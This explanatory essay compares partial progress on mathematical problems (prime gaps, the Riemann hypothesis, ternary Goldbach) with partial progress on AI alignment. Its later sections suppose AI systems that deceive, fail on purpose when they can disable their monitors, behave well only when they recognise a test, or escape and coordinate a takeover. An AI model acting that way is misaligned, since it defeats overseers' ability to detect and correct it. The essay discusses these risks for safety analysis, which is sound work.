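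Before 2013, nobody could prove that any finite gap between primes occurs infinitely often. That year Yitang Zhang proved that some gap of at most 70,000,000 does. James Maynard soon lowered the bound to 600 by a different method, and Polymath, an open online collaboration, reached 246 in 2014. The next improvement came in August 2026, when Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* lowered the bound to 240. According to Chip's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), the company Axiom Math used her ideas to reach 212 within three days. OpenAI then reached 186 with its model GPT-6 Astra.

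The table treats 70,000,000 as the floor and 2 as the ceiling. The bound of 6 depends on an unproved conjecture.

| Bound | Fraction on a plain scale | Fraction on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 99.9991% | 67% |
| 246 | 99.9997% | 72% |
| 240 | 99.9997% | 72% |
| 186 | 99.9997% | 74% |
| 6 | 99.999994% | 94% |

The logarithmic scale gives equal credit for each halving of the bound, which seems more sensible than treating Maynard's result as nearly completing the problem. But there is no reason to think that each halving is equally hard. The floor is also arbitrary, because Zhang didn't try to make his bound small. If he had proved a bound of 7,000,000, the bound of 246 would close 68% of the logarithmic gap instead of 72%. His theorem was the largest advance of all, but it scores zero on both scales because it sets the floor.

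### How a sieve produces a bound

The proofs use sieves, methods that pick out numbers with few small prime factors. In outline:

1. Choose a pattern of numbers to add to n, such as 0, 2 and 6. The pattern mustn't rule itself out. For example, 0, 2 and 4 won't do, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.
2. Give each n a weight, with higher weights where the numbers in its pattern are more likely to be prime.
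3. Show that the weighted average number of primes in the pattern is above 1, for n as large as you like. Some patterns must then contain at least two primes, and the gap between those is at most the length of the pattern.

Longer patterns make the last step easier but give a worse bound. The shortest usable pattern of 50 numbers has length 246, and the shortest pattern of 49 has length 240. The bound can therefore improve only in jumps, and Stadlmann's result was the smallest improvement possible.

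Stadlmann's method was a larger advance than the improvement from 246 to 240 would suggest. The last step needs estimates of how evenly primes are spread among sequences with a constant difference between terms, such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Polymath's 246 relied on an older estimate that covers all differences up to a limit. Newer estimates, of the kind Zhang introduced, go past that limit but cover only some differences. Stadlmann found a way to combine the two kinds of estimate. Her calculation used polynomials of degree at most 21, while Polymath had needed degree 27 to reach 246. She expected more computing power to improve the result further, and presented 240 as a "proof of concept".

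### Why the sieve stops short of 2

Even with perfect calculations, these methods couldn't reach 2 because of the parity barrier, which Atle Selberg identified in the 1940s. A sieve works from counts of the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on in a collection of numbers. Those counts don't show whether a number has an odd or even number of prime factors.

If n and n + 2 are both prime, they have two prime factors between them, an even number. Suppose we delete every n for which n and n + 2 have an even number of prime factors between them, and count every remaining n twice. The counts of multiples should stay almost the same, because even and odd totals seem to be equally common, but the new collection contains no twin primes. An argument that uses only these counts applies equally to both collections, so it can't prove that the original one contains twin primes.

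*Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) notes that Polymath could reach a bound of 6 by assuming the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, a strong unproved statement about how evenly primes are spread. Polymath also showed that the parity barrier rules out 4. The method therefore cannot get below 6, and no improvement in the bound shows how to do so.

Barriers can also show where effort is being wasted. Lewulis studies a part of the sieve in which a certain quantity has to be large. For very long patterns of k numbers, this quantity can't be much more than the natural logarithm of k, and he proves that it is at least log k − 0.274. Better calculations of this kind can therefore gain little for such patterns, so large improvements have to come from elsewhere, such as new estimates of how primes are spread.

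A barrier applies only to arguments that use the information it assumes. In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec overcame the parity barrier in a different problem, when they proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴. Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019) describes another kind of progress, Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman's proof of a version of the twin prime conjecture in finite number systems. The proof did not lower the bound of 246 for ordinary primes, but Maynard was excited because the field had been running out of ideas.

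### The share of zeros on the critical line

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how far the number of primes up to a given value strays from a smooth estimate. Some zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find. The hypothesis states that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a vertical line called the critical line.

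Mathematicians couldn't prove that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function lies on the critical line, so they tried to prove it for as large a share as possible. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are simple and on the critical line* (Lamzouri, 2026) traces the effort back to G. H. Hardy, who proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line. Alpöge and Furman (2026), working with Anthropic's model Claude, made the largest recent advance in *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple and on the critical line*.

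| Year | Mathematicians | Proven share on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Selberg | above zero |
| 1974 | Levinson | 1/3 |
| 1989 | Conrey | 2/5 |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | 5/12 (41.7%) |
| August 2026 | Alpöge and Furman | 67.2% |

By October, *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are distinct* (2026) had raised the share to 67.35%.

The share was a poor guide to how soon the next result would come. Between 1974 and 2020 it rose by 8.3 percentage points, and at that pace it would have reached 100% in about 2342. Yet much of the work behind the 2026 result was decades old. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and proved that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that the function doesn't vanish twice at the same point. *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* (2025) showed that removing the assumption from his proof would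 also prove that two thirds of the zeros are on the line. Alpöge and Furman removed it nine months later. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gives another proof using two papers from about 25 years ago, and asks whether someone could have combined them at the time.

### Why 100% would not have been enough

The share of zeros on the line is the limit of the fraction found up to a given height, as that height grows without end. A limit of 100% still allows exceptions, even infinitely many. For example, there are infinitely many square numbers, but they become rarer among larger numbers: there are 1,000 in the first million whole numbers (0.1%) and a million in the first trillion (0.0001%). In the limit, 100% of whole numbers are not squares. Zeros off the line could be equally rare, and just one would make the hypothesis false.

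Alpöge and Furman point out that the facts their proof relies on aren't enough to rule out exceptions this rare. The same facts hold for certain relatives of the zeta function that are known to have zeros off the line. An argument that proved the hypothesis from those facts alone would also prove it for the relatives, where it is false. As with the parity barrier, raising the number further would not have removed the obstacle.

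Checking zeros one at a time gives a different kind of partial result. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12*, used a computer to confirm that the first 12,363,153,437,138 zeros above the real axis all lie on the line. Because there are infinitely many zeros, this is still 0% of the total. Such checks can also mislead. One standard formula for the number of primes below a given number overestimates it everywhere that anyone has checked directly, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the formula sometimes underestimates it. The first underestimate is probably near 10³¹⁶.

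### The de Bruijn–Newman constant

The hypothesis is also equivalent to a statement about a single number. Nicolaas de Bruijn studied a family of functions, one for each value of t:

H_t(z) = ∫₀^∞ e^(tu²) Φ(u) cos(zu) du

Here Φ is a fixed function that shrinks very quickly. When t is 0, H_t is a rewritten form of the zeta function, and the zeros of H_0 are all real exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. If all the zeros of H_t are real for some t, they are also real for every larger t. The de Bruijn–Newman constant, Λ, is the smallest t for which they are all real, so the hypothesis is true exactly when Λ is at most 0.

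De Bruijn proved in 1950 that the de Bruijn–Newman constant Λ is at most 1/2. A Polymath project lowered this bound to 0.22, and Platt and Trudgian then lowered it to 0.2. A bound of 0 would prove the Riemann hypothesis. With 1/2 as the floor and 0 as the ceiling, the bound of 0.2 closes 60% of the gap.

With Polymath's method, each reduction of the bound takes more computation than the one before, because it requires checking that all the zeta zeros up to a greater height are on the critical line. A bound of 0.2 requires a height of about 2.5 × 10¹², and 0.19 requires slightly more than 10¹³, about four times as high. If each further reduction of 0.01 multiplied the height by four, a bound of 0.10 would require 2.6 × 10¹⁸. No finite check would bring the bound to 0, because a zero off the line could always lie higher up.

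In 2026 mathematicians found ways to derive tighter bounds on Λ from the existing calculations. *Collective Contraction in the de Bruijn–Newman Heat Flow* (2026) lists claimed bounds of 0.1787854 in August and 0.149396 in September. Hakimoglu-Brown (2026), in *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant*, obtained a smaller bound by assuming a result from an unrefereed OpenAI preprint, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. But a positive upper bound on Λ leaves the hypothesis open, as *Certified Collision Exclusion and an Unconditional Upper Bound* (2026) notes about its own bound of 0.156821.

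Charles Newman conjectured in 1976 that Λ is at least 0, which would mean that the Riemann hypothesis, if true, is only "barely so". By finding zeros of the zeta function that lie unusually close together, researchers raised the proven lower bound from −50 in 1988 to about −10⁻¹¹ in 2011, closing more than 99.99999999% of the gap to 0. Rodgers and Tao (2018) then proved the conjecture in *The De Bruijn-Newman constant is non-negative* without extending those calculations. They showed that if Λ were negative, the zeros would be spaced more evenly than mathematicians already knew them to be.

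### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The share of zeros on the line is therefore 100%, with no exceptions. Together with the lower bound by Rodgers and Tao, the proof also makes Λ exactly 0.

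Neither the share of zeros nor the bound on Λ seems to have led to the work in Alpöge's timeline. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the timeline includes determinants, theta lifts and calculations about divisibility. None of these is a step from 67% of the zeros to a larger share, or from one bound on Λ to a smaller one. Anthropic had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis, and Claude failed but raised the share to 67.2%.

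The two numbers stood at 67.35% and a bound on Λ of about 0.15 just weeks before the complete proof. Neither indicated that a proof was near.

### Ternary Goldbach: a number that did lead to a proof

The ternary Goldbach conjecture states that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. For example, 21 = 3 + 7 + 11. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved it for all odd numbers above some threshold, but his proof gave no value for the threshold. Later mathematicians found one and brought it down:

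| Year | Mathematicians | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Borozdkin | a number with 4 million digits |
| 1989 | Chen and Wang | 10^43,000 |
| 2002 | Liu and Wang | 10^1,346 |
| 2013 | Helfgott | 10^27 |

Computers could check the numbers below the threshold if it was low enough. Harald Helfgott and David Platt verified every odd number up to about 8.9 × 10³⁰ without testing each one. Others had already shown that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes, so an odd number is the sum of three primes if subtracting some prime from it leaves an even number in that range. Helfgott and Platt therefore needed only a list of primes, each less than 4 × 10¹⁸ above the last, and a few trillion primes are enough to reach 8.9 × 10³⁰. Helfgott's threshold was lower than that, so his proof and the computation together covered every case.

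The fraction would have been no help in predicting when this would happen. With Borozdkin's threshold as the floor and the limit of the computer check as the ceiling, the 2002 threshold had closed essentially 100% of the gap on a linear scale and 99.97% on a logarithmic one. But checking the remaining 10^1,346 cases was impossible, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The threshold was worth lowering because mathematicians knew that any threshold within reach of a computer would finish the proof, with no further ideas needed. There was also good evidence that such a threshold existed. In 1997 Jean-Marc Deshouillers and colleagues had completed the proof assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions. Helfgott needed much less than the full hypothesis, because Platt had checked enough of those functions'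 zeros by computer. With prime gaps, a computer couldn't finish the proof in this way, because a bound of 186, or even 6, doesn't leave a finite list of cases to check.

### What mathematicians value besides the number

Mathematicians often judge a partial result by what others can do with it. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* reports that Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who worked on both Polymath projects, was relieved that Stadlmann had published her proof before the AI companies announced stronger bounds. Her 240 was the weakest of the three new bounds, but it came with a method that nobody had used on the problem before, and Axiom Math's 212 depended on it.

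In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao gave a similar reason for caring about the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. An improvement that uses only familiar tools may bring the number closer to its target without bringing mathematicians closer to such a discovery. William Thurston went further in a 1994 essay cited in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, arguing that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people understand mathematics, not by how many theorems they produce.

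By that standard, even a complete solution can fall short. Tao said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to The New Indian Express. Maynard was excited by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" and noted that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That may be changing quickly. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). She built on a simplification and a guide that other mathematicians wrote in the days after the announcement.

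The numbers are still useful, because a record gives a new method a test whose result its inventor can't dispute. Stadlmann proved that combining the two kinds of estimate helps by reaching 240. She used a smaller set of polynomials than Polymath, so the gain didn't come from extra computing power.

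## Whether partial closure has value when only a complete solution counts

A mathematical conjecture stays open until someone proves it completely, but a partial result does no harm and mathematicians can keep trying. Some alignment researchers think their problem is also all-or-nothing but allows only one attempt, because the first serious failure may be final. Others think a partly aligned AI system is useful in itself and can help people align the next one. The two groups can agree on the fraction of the gap closed and still disagree about its value.

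### The all-or-nothing view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try". In his view, developers will at some point run an AI system that could kill everyone, and if it is misaligned, nobody will survive to fix the mistake. Developers can experiment on weaker systems first, but the lessons must carry over to a system with options that no earlier one had. He expects some problems to appear only at that stage, for example when a system first has a real chance of overpowering its operators.

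In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a system that could carry out one extremely powerful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in making human extinction less than almost certain, and that reducing the risk to 5% would then take only slightly more effort. His standard for a solution is therefore well below perfection, but a method that fails to meet it gets no credit for coming close.

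A gap-closed fraction can show that a method helps without showing whether it helps enough. The same distinction came up in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Critics argued that researchers can learn a lot from experiments before the critical try, the one attempt that has to succeed. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that this misses the point, because he accepts that experiments teach researchers something but doubts that they teach enough. One commenter compared the critics to someone who is asked whether a painter will sell enough paintings to cover the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money.

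Nate Soares argues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that most research plans don't address the decisive part of the problem. He expects AI systems' abilities to start improving rapidly in many areas at once, while their alignment fails to keep up. As an illustration, he imagines someone scanning animals' brains throughout evolution with tools that work well for vision and still work on primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools can't show what it is thinking. Soares supports interpretability research, but says its progress so far is consistent with never reaching the level of understanding needed.

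In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth offers a reason why researchers would close the easy part of a gap first. He imagines two newcomers. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows, realizes she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob studies debate, produces modest but tangible results, and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of those who remain will work on problems that yield results, whether or not those problems matter.

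Suppose alignment consisted of nine easy subproblems and one hard one. A score that weighted them equally could reach 90% before anyone made progress on the hard one, and anyone who extrapolated from its steady rise would wrongly expect the last 10% soon.

Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers work this way and concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The experiments with automated researchers give him some support, since their designers chose problems partly because a score could determine success, but that doesn't make the problems unimportant.

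On the all-or-nothing view, a project certain to close exactly 90% of the gap may be worth less than one with a small chance of solving the whole problem. Soares says he would start to think the odds were favourable if 200 people were pursuing about a hundred largely unrelated approaches, each of which would solve a big part of the problem if it worked. If 100 independent approaches each had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 63%.

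### The incremental view

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says in *Alignment MVP* that people may be unable to find a once-and-for-all solution to alignment. He suggests aiming instead for a "minimal viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version worth having. Here it would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

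Measurable progress is central to this plan, because researchers can change a method, see whether results improve, and try again. Leike also argues that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, so people could check work they couldn't have done themselves. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he says "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Transformer notes that AI has advanced more gradually than some people feared, giving researchers many successive versions to learn from.

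The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to define what a solution would be. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, he says that people will have solved the problem when they have done four things:

- avoided a bad AI takeover
- built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agents
- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence
- become able to get a significant portion of those benefits from some of those agents

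The first condition is all-or-nothing, but the last allows for partial success. In the same notes, Carlsmith says he isn't asking for confidence that a solution would work for the most powerful AI that physics allows. He also sets aside a much lower standard, which would require only building an AI that can do one impressive task with a less than 50% chance of killing everyone.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith adds that a solution of this kind would give people safe, superintelligent help with the more demanding goals it leaves open. He acknowledges that it might not be enough on its own if developers still faced strong competitive pressure.

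Leike and Carlsmith hope that AI systems will become good enough to help before they become too powerful to correct, and this doesn't require every percentage point to be valuable.

### Proportional, threshold and compounding value

If people can notice and repair each failure, the value of closing part of a gap is roughly proportional to the fraction closed. A coding assistant that makes 97% fewer mistakes saves its users about 97% of the trouble, if the mistakes are equally serious.

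Other problems have a threshold. The ternary Goldbach conjecture was still open after the bound above which it was known to hold fell to 10^1,346, and the proof was finished only when the bound reached 10^27. Yudkowsky's first critical try also has a threshold if the system either meets it or kills everyone.

The value of partial closure can also depend on how many decisions a system makes. Suppose an AI system fails seriously in 1 of every 100 decisions, and a new method closes 97% of the gap to zero, leaving a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If the system makes 10,000 decisions and its failures are independent, the chance of no failure is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. Closing 99.99% of the gap would raise that chance to about 99%.

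| Share of gap closed | Failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 decisions | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 | 100 | practically zero |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 97% | 3 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The third column supports the incremental view. If people can repair failures and each does the same harm, closing 97% of the gap removes 97% of the harm. The last column is closer to the all-or-nothing view. If one failure is final, closing the first 90% of the gap achieves almost nothing by itself, while going from 97% to 99.9% raises the chance of survival by about 85 percentage points.

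For small failure rates, a simple formula gives the last column:

chance of no failure ≈ e^(−N × p × (1 − g))

How much of the gap someone needs to close depends on how much they use the system. Suppose it originally fails on 1% of decisions, and failures are independent. Closing 97% of the gap then gives a 97% chance of no failure over 100 decisions. For a 99% chance of no failure over a million decisions, 99.9999% of the gap would have to be closed.

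Early progress can still matter when a single failure can't be undone. A method that closes 99.9% of the gap may be developed from one that closed 97%. Closing 97% of the gap also raises the average number of decisions up to and including the first failure from 100 to about 3,300, which could be enough for someone who needs the system for one short project and can then replace it.

Many kinds of failure will be repairable in some cases but not in others. Suppose training has closed 97% of the gap, and a monitor catches and reverses 99% of the remaining failures. The monitor raises the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without an irreversible failure from 5% to 97%. If it catches and reverses only half of those failures, the chance is 22%. A monitor could perform much worse in use than in testing, because the failures that survive training may also be the hardest to detect.

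### Failures that happen together or by choice

These calculations assume that failures are independent. Copies of the same model are likely to share weaknesses, so one unusual situation could make them all fail.

Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions a year and average three failures. Each of system A's decisions has an independent 3-in-10,000 chance of failing. System B works perfectly except in a year when a rare event makes all 10,000 decisions fail, which has a 3-in-10,000 chance of happening. System A has a 5% chance of a year without failures, and system B has a 99.97% chance. B is much safer if even one failure would be irrecoverable, but A is safer if people can repair a few failures at a time and not thousands. A gap-closed fraction based on the average failure rate would be the same for both.

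A commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes such a rare event at Chernobyl. According to the comment, at least two people had worked out in advance how that type of reactor could explode, and its manuals prohibited running it near those conditions. But to tell how close they were, operators needed a value that the control system didn't display and that a computer in a separate building had to calculate. Performance on ordinary days would have revealed little about this danger.

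An AI system could also choose when to fail. Suppose it cooperates except when it has a chance to disable its monitors, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. Its average failure rate would match that of a system that makes one careless mistake per 10,000 decisions. Its failure rate would be zero in tests that never offer that chance.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith considers how such choices could combine. One AI system might be able to take over alone, or several might have to coordinate. Many systems could also disempower people without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short enough time. People may have dealt with one escaped system before a second gets going if the escapes are six months apart, but they may not have if the escapes are only a few days apart. A war or natural disaster could give many systems the same opportunity at once,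 and one system's attempt could prompt others to join in. The average failure rate doesn't show how likely failures are to coincide.

### Measures of rare and severe failures

When failures are rare, researchers can report the highest failure rate consistent with their tests. If a system passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Suppose the original failure rate was 1 in 100, and the system now passes all of 1,000 tests. The measured fraction of the gap closed is 100%, but the true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which would mean the method closed only 70% of the gap. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million, at the same confidence level, would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

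Researchers can also estimate rates that are too low to observe in testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request in every test might still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of complying. Because a language model assigns probabilities to the tokens it might produce, researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. They can calculate this for many requests and see how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. If the highest probability is 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 requests and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000 requests, it would reach 1 in 10 among a million requests if the trend continued.

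This uses the worst cases, which have little effect on an average. But the trend may not continue, real users may send different requests, and researchers have to know which answers would be harmful.

Another approach is to search for the worst case, as Chen and colleagues did in their Petri audits. This can reveal severe failures that random testing would miss, but not how often they would occur in normal use. It also can't rule out worse failures that the auditor didn't find.

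None of these measures is reliable if the system behaves well because it recognizes the test. In that case, it may be more useful to measure how much damage the system could do if it tried. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between relying on an AI system's motives and making sure it couldn't take over even if it tried. A developer who denies a system access to the software that monitors it reduces the possible harm without having to estimate how likely the system is to abuse that access.

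### Can people recover from the failures?

Some deadly threats allow more than one attempt. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discuss an asteroid heading for Earth. People can learn from a failed mission if there is time to send another, but if they rely on a shield close to Earth, they find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives.

Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any single AI system from gaining the power to take over by keeping power widely distributed and improving defences. He is less hopeful about preventing groups of AI systems from gaining that power, because people may need some powerful systems to defend against others. He also notes that people sometimes succeed at a difficult task on the first attempt, as when they landed on the Moon after practising under similar but less dangerous conditions. People disagree about whether safe tests of AI can be similar enough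 to the dangerous conditions.

People have recovered from the alignment failures seen so far, and some failures led to better tests. Anthropic, for example, expanded its audits after its models' cybersecurity incidents. This supports Leike's claim that developers can improve their safeguards as they go. But it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he also expects people to survive the mistakes of systems too weak to prevent correction.

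One commenter hopes that interpretability will catch some critical failures early enough to make them ordinary, recoverable ones. On that view, an interpretability method can be valuable without explaining all of a model's behaviour, but it must explain the part that gives warning of a disaster.

### Is the remainder the same kind of problem?

If the remaining failures are like those already fixed, more of the same work should reduce them further. Sam Marks, in a comment quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, argues that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise. Soares doesn't expect much more advance warning than researchers already have. He compares the field to pandemic planners who mostly encourage people to eat better to strengthen their immune systems, which might do some good but wouldn't prepare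 anyone for the worst outbreaks.

The experimental results are mixed. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on larger models, so some improvements carry over. But the best deception method closed a much smaller share of the gap in three-turn audits than on benchmarks. The audits evidently included failures that responded less well to the same training, and some failures have no benchmark at all. Mathematics has precedents for both outcomes. Lowering the ternary Goldbach threshold led to a proof, while the sieve methods for prime gaps face a known barrier.

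Researchers could test this more directly by choosing a training method and then applying it, unchanged, to failures that other people discover later. If it removed the new failures about as well as the old ones, that would be evidence that they were the same kind of problem. But even repeated success would be weak evidence about failures that appear only when a system becomes powerful enough to take over, which are the failures that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

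### Can partly aligned systems help to close the gap?

Leike's plan depends on AI systems doing most of the research. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said he would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which could multiply research output by a hundred or a thousand. If all tasks take people equally long and the AI systems take no human time, the same number of people can complete 100 times as much research when they do only 1% of the tasks.

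The last few percent matter in the incremental plan too. Automating 90% of the work multiplies output by 10, and automating the next 9% multiplies it by another 10. If people have to spend 5% of the original time checking results, output can't rise more than twentyfold, however fast the AI systems are. But partial automation still has value, unlike partial progress toward a threshold, since automating half of the work already doubles output.

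Current systems can do part of this work. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced all ten failures they worked on, and each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour paid to human researchers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first and using it to help automate conceptual research safely. He thinks this has a real chance of working but could also plausibly fail.

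Yudkowsky doubts that any AI system can be both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to remove the danger. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues worry about undetected research errors. They distinguish these from a failure to find any solution, because developers who know they have failed can still decide not to deploy the system.

Errors could also accumulate over generations of AI systems. Suppose each generation helps to align the next, and each of the first ten steps has a 3% chance of a fatal mistake. The chance that all ten succeed is 74%. If the risk starts at 3% but better research halves it from each step to the next, the chance of success rises to 94%. If the work gets harder and the risk instead grows by a fifth at each step, the chance falls to 44%.

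Nobody knows which of these patterns is realistic. The closest experiment, Chen and colleagues' test with Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, covered only one step and only failures that an existing audit could detect.
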